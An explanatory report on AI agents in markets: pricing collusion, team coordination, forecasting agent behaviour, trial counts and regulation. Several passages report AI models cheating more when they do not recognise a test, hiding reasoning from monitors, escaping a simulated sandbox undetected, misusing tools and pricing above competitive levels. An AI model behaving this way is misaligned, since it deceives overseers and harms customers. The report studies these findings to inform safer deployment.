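Fish and colleagues also paired a GPT-4 agent given the reminder about profit with one given the reminder about lower prices. Both still charged more than the competitive price. The agent reminded about lower prices charged less than its competitor and earned more, so a company whose agent avoids price wars may lose profit to one whose agent doesn't.

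The evidence on mixed populations has a large gap, because neither comparison tested different models, such as Claude and Gemini, against each other. The two model sizes were versions of the same model, and the two prompts ran on the same GPT-4. The evidence from a real market comes from older pricing software. A study of German petrol stations by Assad and colleagues, cited by Keppo and colleagues, found that such software raised profit margins only where all the local competitors had adopted it. Some airlines, including Delta and Virgin Atlantic, have now adopted generative AI pricing tools, according to Fish and colleagues.

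Mixing models helps less against shared errors. If the 1,000 savers from the earlier example are split evenly among five models whose errors are unrelated, the standard deviation of the share that sells falls from 30 percentage points to 13, compared with 1 if all the agents were fully independent. Models that learned from much of the same text may also share some errors, which would raise the figure above 13. A market with several popular models is still much less diverse than a market of people deciding separately.

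### One agent for everyone, or one each

Customers lose when pricing agents coordinate well, but people who share a budget or a calendar need their agents to coordinate. Anthropic found that agents with incompatible goals can end up in open conflict, and models differ widely in how well they resolve it.

Paliskara and colleagues (discussed in the section on bargaining) tested milder cases, in which users' requests compete but leave room for compromise. The table shows how much lower teams with one agent per user scored than a single agent serving all users. Each score is a percentage of the best possible result.

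| | Opus 5: team | Opus 5: single agent | Sonnet 5: team | Sonnet 5: single agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers sharing a computing budget | 30% | 64% | 12% | 32% |
| Programmers sharing a release deadline | 81% | 92% | 78% | 93% |
| Urgent patients at a fully booked clinic | 71% | 84% | 65% | 74% |

In the fourth environment, group orders and bookings, the single agent honoured a particular user's request about twice as often as the team did.

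Unlike the agents that flooded the job queue, many agents in the teams with a shared budget did nothing. As teams grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever did anything fell from 66 to 10 per cent. No agent had the job of deciding which work mattered most. Adding a leader told to rank jobs by value raised the scores of teams of four and eight above those of the single agent, but the largest teams still scored lower than the single agent.

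Having a leader did not help with the group orders, where the problem was timing. The agent that placed the order had almost always been sent the user's request, but when it placed the order, it had that message in view only 47 to 67 per cent of the time. Blocking payment until the agent had read its messages fixed 73 per cent of Opus 5's failed orders, while rerunning them without that change fixed 46 per cent.

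At the clinic, the teams needed firmer instructions, mainly to give urgent patients a same-day appointment rather than any alternative. With these, the success rate of Opus 5 teams rose from 71 to 95 per cent, above the single agent's 84. The single agent hadn't received the same instructions, so this doesn't show that a team is better. Opus 5 teams also did better without direct messages, probably because they could still read the shared patient notes.

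A single agent for everyone is a sensible arrangement for a shared calendar, but in the pricing game it would be a monopolist.

### When people know that others may use AI

Many markets will also include people who make their own decisions. *Cooperation and Coordination When Others May Use AI* (Atella-Suri and Kube, May 2026) reports on an online experiment with volunteers from the University of Bonn's subject pool. The volunteers played one round of the public goods game, with the same 20 tokens and payoffs as the classroom version described earlier.

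The main comparison is between people who weren't allowed to use AI themselves. Those who knew that nobody in the group could use it contributed 9.53 tokens on average, compared with 7.39 for those who knew that others might use it. The paper calls this a fall of about 29 per cent, but measured from 9.53 it is 22 per cent. If everyone in a group reduced their contribution by that much, each would earn about 24.4 tokens instead of 25.7.

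The same people then played a weakest-link game, in which the lowest contribution determines what everyone gets from a joint project. Each of the four players earns 32 coins if all contribute their full 20 hours, but a player who gives 20 hours earns nothing if anyone else contributes nothing. Average effort fell from 12.62 hours to 10.4 when others might use AI. Atella-Suri and Kube had thought that AI might help, because people would expect advised players to see the benefit of a joint effort.

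People's rules for responding to others hardly changed, and similar shares were willing to match what the rest of the group gave. They may have given less because they expected others to give less. This explanation fits the weakest-link game better, because participants there predicted significantly lower effort from the others. Some may also have disliked being denied a tool that others could use, which is different from distrusting AI.

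Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025) had earlier found a similar effect when AI makes the decision itself. People became less fair, trusting and cooperative when ChatGPT chose for their partner. According to Atella-Suri and Kube's summary of that study, this happened only when people knew ChatGPT was choosing, not when they were unsure. In the Bonn study, the possibility that others had used AI was enough.

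The effect may weaken once people can see what the others do. *Normative Equivalence in human–AI Cooperation* (2026) concludes that in groups that include an AI, cooperation depends on how members behave, not on whether one of them is an AI. The participants in Bonn, by contrast, played each game once and learned nothing about their partners beforehand, so they could respond only to the possible use of AI.

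## What evidence would justify relying on a model

As an invented example, a hotel wants a model to haggle with suppliers over towels, kettles and light bulbs. The manager has read that the model did well in a published bargaining test. That result justifies giving it a budget only if five claims are true:

| Claim | What would support it |
|---|---|
| The measurement is repeatable | Running the same prompts again, then changing the wording and the order of options |
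| It measures the intended tendency | Measuring the tendency in a second way and getting a similar result |
| It predicts behaviour in the job | Comparing test results with decisions recorded in the job |
| That behaviour suits the principal | Having the principal judge sample decisions |
| It still holds for the version in use | Repeating the tests on that exact release |

Someone who is 90 per cent sure of each of the five claims, given the ones above it, should be only 59 per cent sure that all of them are true. The published experiments provide plenty of evidence about repeatability but very little about prediction.

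### Repeatable, and about the right thing

Mikaelson and colleagues took their two measures of stability from psychology, test-retest reliability (giving the same test twice) and parallel-forms reliability (giving two versions of one test). Several current models do very well on both when tested with a small gamble. But repeatable answers can still be wrong, like those of a broken scale that always shows 70 kilograms.

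Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what its name suggests. *Agentic Large Language Models* raises the question of what it means to measure a trait in an AI system, since a model can give the same answers as people through a quite different process. Tests that use gambles have a more ordinary problem, seen earlier with Claude Opus 5 and autonomy. A model may take the sure amount out of caution, or because it has no use for more of what is on offer.

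The difference would matter to the hotel. A model that turns down a risky bulk order of towels because it avoids risk will turn down other risky orders too. If it turned the order down because the hotel already has enough towels, the hotel can't use that choice to predict how the model would handle an order of kettles.

A practical check is to measure caution with several tasks, such as gambles, portfolios and realistic stock orders, and see whether the same models are cautious in each. The token gambles and portfolio questions described earlier gave different results, which suggests that a single "risk aversion" score covers more than one thing.

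### From the laboratory to the job

Economists debated whether laboratory games predict behavior elsewhere long before language models existed. In *What Do Laboratory Experiments Measuring Social Preferences Reveal about the Real World?* (2007), Levitt and List argued that generosity in a laboratory game depends not only on how generous people are but also on who is watching, how the experimenter describes the choice, how much money is at stake and who volunteers. One of their examples was List's work with sports card dealers. In an experiment, dealers gave better cards to buyers who offered more money. At a real card show, when they didn't know that anyone was recording them, many dealers did this much less.

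The economist Colin Camerer later replied that laboratory and field results agree fairly well when the two situations closely match. Both positions imply that the hotel should make its test as much like the job as possible. Most of Levitt and List's doubts also apply to models, which may detect that they are being tested, make different offers when the setting changes, and often make more cautious choices as the stakes rise.

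Testing whether a game predicts how models behave in a job means comparing the same models' results in both. This takes more models than most studies include. With five models, as in the bargaining tournament by Bergemann and colleagues, the correlation between game and job results would have to exceed about 0.88 to be statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level. With 25 models, as in Affonso's games, 0.40 would be enough.

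Mikaelson and colleagues have not yet tested whether their risk profiles predict what a model does as an agent, such as cheating on a task, but they plan to. They also point out that adjusting its caution to the situation may help a model serve its user better, but makes its behaviour in a test a worse guide to what it will do elsewhere.

### Forecasting the next decision

It is easier to test whether an agent's earlier decisions predict its later ones in the same kind of task. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart tested this in two bargaining games in *Predicting Decisions of AI Agents from Limited Interaction through Text-Tabular Modeling* (May 2026). In one game, two agents divided a sum of money that shrank with delay. In the other, a buyer and a seller haggled over a price.

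The researchers trained a statistical program on games between 13 leading models, then tested how well it predicted the decisions of 91 unfamiliar agents that students had built for a competition in December 2025. These agents all ran on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash models, but had different prompts and extra rules written by the students. The program had access to up to 16 of each agent's earlier games, but not to its prompt or code.

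Accuracy here is the chance that the program gives an offer the agent accepted a higher probability of acceptance than one it refused. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect forecasting scores 1. In the division game, the program scored 0.67 with no earlier games, 0.75 with four and 0.83 with sixteen. In the price game, its score rose from 0.81 to 0.85. The program also predicted the agent's next proposal for dividing $10,000, with a typical error of $473 after sixteen games. Gemini 2.5 Flash, when simply asked for a forecast, was less accurate, especially when predicting amounts.

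Much of this accuracy came from knowing the situation rather than the agent. When the researchers removed the marker that showed which games were the agent's own, the score fell only from 0.83 to 0.78 in the division game and barely fell in the price game. When they instead removed details such as the current offer and the round, the price game score dropped to 0.62.

Sixteen games are therefore enough to make useful forecasts of an agent's next move in the same game, though the program still ranked about one in six pairs of offers in the wrong order. A firm testing its own agent is better placed because it can run as many games as it likes. But forecasting one bargaining game from another doesn't show that either game predicts how the agent would buy from a real supplier.

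Even a simulation of the same game may not show how well an agent will do in live play. In *How Behavioral Structure Shapes Agent Strategy in Language-Based Economic Games*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared bargaining agents with and without extra information about how the opponent was playing. The informed agents did slightly worse in simulated division games. In a live trial of 334 games, they did 2.5 percentile points better, but the difference was within the margin of error. The trial was too small to show whether the simulation had been wrong.

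### Forecasts checked against real use

The most direct evidence on prediction comes from OpenAI, which can see what its models do after release. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took real ChatGPT conversations with an older model, removed the last reply and had the new model write a replacement. Another model then went through the new replies and counted instances of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deceiving the user about tool use. For GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their forecasts before looking at the real rates after release.

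Across three releases, forecast and real rates of misbehaviour had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, but many forecasts were wrong by a factor of two to five. Some kinds of misbehaviour are far more common than others, so forecasts that rank them nearly correctly can produce a high correlation despite errors of this size. The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model calls a search tool just to do a sum. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

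Over all 20 categories, the simulation did no better on average than assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as its predecessor. However, it was closer than that assumption in eight of the 11 categories where the real rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. Categories with changes this large matter most to someone deciding whether to upgrade, but nobody knows in advance which ones they will be.

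The largest errors came mainly from differences between the simulated and real software, such as tools that behaved differently, and less from changes in what users asked. The researchers estimate that without those differences, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold instead of 21-fold. The hotel could use the same method by replaying last year's negotiations with a new model, but it would need to connect the model to the same price lists and ordering system.

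Outsiders can do something similar with public data. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) replayed about 100,000 conversations that volunteers had shared in 2023 and 2024. Their forecasts were off by a factor of about three on average. For the six kinds of misbehaviour most closely tied to agents' work, such as lying about tools, the errors were about 37 times as large as for the rest. Old chats therefore seem reasonable for testing a model that gives advice, but poor for testing one that acts on someone's behalf. None of OpenAI's categories measures caution or fairness, so forecasts of those traits would need to be checked separately.

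### How many clean trials are enough

Some failures are rare but serious, such as ordering 4,000 kettles instead of 40. Suppose an agent completes n test orders without a failure of this kind. If the true failure rate is p and the orders are independent, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the rate at which a clean run would happen only 5 per cent of the time:

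(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 3,000 clean orders, the hotel can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is no higher than about 1 in 1,000. A single failure among the 3,000 would raise that bound to about 1.6 in 1,000. Sheahan and Carroll apply the same arithmetic to their 100,000 conversations, which have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one instance of a failure that occurs at a rate of 0.003 per cent.

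The orders have to be independent, though, and repeated answers to one prompt are not. If a tester writes 30 prompts and runs each 100 times, the replies to any one prompt will tend to succeed or fail together. With m runs per prompt and a correlation of ρ between runs of the same prompt, the number of trials that effectively count is

total trials / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

For an assumed ρ of 0.5, this is 3,000 / (1 + 99 × 0.5), or about 59. The bound is then 3/59, about 5 per cent. The same 3,000 trials are worth much more with more varied prompts:

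| Design, with ρ = 0.5 | Trials that count | Upper bound after no failures |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 prompts, run once each | 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 600 prompts, run 5 times each | 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 30 prompts, run 100 times each | 59 | 5% |

More repeats can't fix the last design. With 30 prompts and a ρ of 0.5, the trials are never equivalent to more than 60 independent ones, however many times the tester runs each prompt. Repeats add even less when the model is very stable. If it always gives the same answer to the same prompt, ρ is 1, the 3,000 trials count as 30 and the bound is about 10 per cent. Stability is welcome in use, but it means that a tester has to add different prompts instead of repeating the same ones.

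The tester also can't estimate ρ from a clean run, because it contains no failures to compare. They have to assume a value or estimate it from a similar test that did produce failures. The bound covers only orders like the ones in the test, so three thousand orders for towels are weak evidence about the first order for a boiler.

### When the model suspects a test

A larger sample doesn't help if the model behaves differently because it suspects it is being tested. The UK's AI Security Institute examines models before their release, and its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening. In 96 per cent of runs in one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to a news report on the findings, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

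A model can consider that it may be in a test without acting on that thought. Anthropic's own audit of Mythos 5.2 comes closer to measuring whether the thought affects behaviour, because reviewers looked inside the model for signs that awareness of a test had shaped its choices. They found such signs in 43 per cent of the audit transcripts, up from 32 per cent for Claude Opus 5. But cheema (2026) points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic gives little idea of how much the choices changed, or in which direction.

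A model may behave better when it recognises that it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), peralice put Claude Fable 5.2 in a situation that tempts models to cheat, and it cheated in 34 per cent of runs. When peralice added the line "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour", the rate fell to 7 per cent. The same line barely affected the older Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57 per cent of runs without it and 53 per cent with it. The experiment covered one situation and took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative. If the pattern holds, someone who tests Fable 5.2 in a setting it recognises as a test could record a rate of 7 per cent and then see 34 per cent in use, and thousands of extra trials would only make the 7 per cent figure more precise.

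Tests can also make a model look worse than it is. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) studied how agents respond to warnings and restrictions during long tasks. All six models did worse in safety evaluations than in comparable real use. Telling an agent only that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it the evaluation's purpose made a large one. The results moved in opposite directions depending on whether the stated purpose was correct.

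That may explain the result for Fable 5.2, since the added line also revealed what the benchmark measured. It can't be the full explanation, because the results of other studies conflict. The review *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that voiced suspicion of being tested had little effect on open reasoning models in one study but made a model less likely to act covertly in another. Checking a model's reasoning for signs of suspicion isn't enough either. In one experiment described in the review, training on documents about how evaluations work made models score as safer, although they never mentioned being in a test.

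Economic games are probably easy to recognise as tests, because few customers ask a chatbot to choose between option J and option F for points. Replaying real requests is a better approach. Williams and colleagues found that their replayed conversations raised suspicion of testing about as often as real use did, and far less often than traditional tests did.

### Whether the behaviour suits the principal

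Even a perfect forecast of what a model will do doesn't show whether anyone would want the model to do it. One source of evidence on this is what people in general approve of. Niszczota and Antoniou collected such judgements from 2,658 people, and note that beliefs about what is appropriate help predict what people do.

But people can approve of a behavior in general and not want it from their own agent. Niszczota and Antoniou compare delegation to driverless cars. People agree that a car should sacrifice its driver if that saves more lives, but they don't want to own such a car. They might likewise approve of agents that split every gain evenly but choose a tougher one for themselves.

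It is therefore better to ask the principal directly. Before the agent spends anything, the hotel manager could go through 50 past purchases and choose between two realistic options for each, such as a cheaper kettle next month or a more expensive one tomorrow. The agent then makes the same choices without seeing the manager's answers. The cases where they differ show which instructions are missing. The manager should also repeat a few of the choices a week later, because any inconsistency in the manager's answers limits how well an agent could match them.

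### An adviser

Advice has its effect through what people do with it, so an evaluation should measure what happens to them as well as the quality of the advice. The strongest test is a trial that compares the model with human professionals. For example, a financial firm could give 200 client files to both the model and licensed advisers, and have reviewers rate the recommendations without knowing which came from the model. It could then randomly assign new clients to the model, a professional or the help they would otherwise have had, and compare their finances a year later. The third group matters because many people who ask a chatbot for advice don't have a professional adviser.

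The acceptable error rate depends on whether the client can catch the errors. A rate of up to 5 per cent might be tolerable for obvious mistakes, but it is too high for mistakes that clients rarely notice.

### A delegate with a spending cap

A cap limits the damage if the ordering software enforces it, rather than the model. The most that one bad order can lose is the cap, so after n clean and independent orders the expected loss per order from serious failures is at most about

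cap × 3/n

This gives a simple rule for raising the spending cap in stages. If the hotel can accept an expected loss of $1 per order, 300 orders without a mistake justify a cap of $100, and 3,000 justify a cap of $1,000. Some models become more cautious as sums grow, and other habits may change too, so each stage needs enough orders close to its own cap, and 3,000 orders for $20 of light bulbs would not justify a cap of $1,000.

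The rule doesn't cover slightly bad prices, which can cost more in total than rare disasters. People in Project Deal did not reliably notice such prices. The hotel could detect them by randomly assigning purchases to the agent or its usual buyer and comparing what they pay. If prices for similar items have a standard deviation of $10, the hotel would need about 250 purchases in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting an average difference of $2.50. A large company makes that many purchases in a week, but a household never will, so it would have to rely on someone else's published trial.

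### An unsupervised trader

It is hard to gather enough evidence to rely on a model that trades shares with nobody checking. It may make thousands of trades a day, but they all respond to the same news, so a day is closer to one trial than to thousands. At about 250 trading days a year, 3,000 days without a disaster would take 12 years, and developers replace models within months. Six months without a disaster would be evidence only that the chance of one is below about 2.4 per cent a day, which would still allow six disastrous days a year.

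Replaying old market data gives more days to test a model on, but the model's training data may include what happened on those days. A replay also leaves out how the market would have reacted to the model's trades and to those of other copies making the same choice.

No realistic track record can therefore justify leaving such a trader entirely unsupervised. Protection has to come from outside the model, through limits on position size and daily losses, and software that stops trading when the model reaches either limit.

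A second model watching for odd behaviour helps, but it is a weaker safeguard than a fixed limit. AISI tested whether models could escape a simulated sandbox (a closed environment) while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. According to 凤凰网, 45 per cent of Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without triggering an alarm, compared with less than 15 per cent for earlier models. These figures come from the least protected sandbox and a version with its safeguards switched off, and the model refused to try in 64 per cent of runs.

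### New versions and records of outcomes

A clean record applies only to the version of the model that was tested. When the developer replaces that version, n goes back to zero, at least for failures that the new one might have introduced. The firm can first run a saved set of real decisions through both versions and have a person review the cases where they differ. If the two agree on 980 out of 1,000, the person has only 20 to read. This finds changes efficiently but misses any mistake that both versions make, so the firm still needs to repeat the original tests afterwards. A change to the prompt or to the connected tools needs the same check, as the calculator-hacking forecast showed.

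Logs of real outcomes provide evidence that tests cannot. A useful log records the model version, the instructions, what the model could see, what it decided and what happened afterwards, such as a refund, a late delivery or a missed loan payment. Because these decisions are real, it matters much less that a model may behave differently when a situation looks like a test.

Logs also omit some outcomes. A lender finds out whether approved applicants repay, but not whether rejected applicants would have. The log can therefore look excellent even if the model turns down good applicants. The lender could check for this by approving a small random share of the applicants whom the model would narrowly reject, and accepting some losses.

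Written reasoning is also becoming a less complete record of why a model made a decision. In AISI's tests, GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing out any steps. For earlier models the limit was about 6 minutes. OpenAI has found that its agents write much less reasoning when they know a monitor is present. A firm checking whether an agent overpays should look at the prices before the explanations.

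### What regulators ask of firms

Banks have used statistical models for decades, and their supervisors ask for much the same evidence. In their 2011 *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, the US Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency said that validating a model should include checking whether its design is sound, monitoring it in use, and comparing its outputs with what actually happened. They also said the people doing this should be independent and expert enough to challenge the model.

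The 2011 text defines a model as a method that turns input data into quantitative estimates. A program that estimates the chance of default clearly fits this definition, but a chatbot that discusses mortgages in prose may not. A bank therefore needs to check whether its supervisor's current guidance covers the language model it wants to use. The tests are worth doing even if the guidance doesn't cover it.

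The European Union's AI Act, a binding law adopted in 2024, classes AI systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, except those used to detect fraud. Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, use suitable data, build in automatic logging and human oversight, and reach an appropriate level of accuracy. They must also monitor the system after its release, and a substantial modification requires a new compliance assessment. Lenders that use a system must assign competent people to oversee it, keep its logs for at least six months and, before first using it, assess its effect on fundamental rights.

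The Act originally set August 2026 as the date for these duties. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest, so a lender has to check which date is in force. The high-risk list covers credit scoring and the pricing of life and health insurance, but not investment advice or shopping agents, which remain subject to ordinary financial and consumer law. The Act sets no maximum failure rate for any of these uses, so the firm has to decide whether a rate of 1 in 1,000 is good enough.
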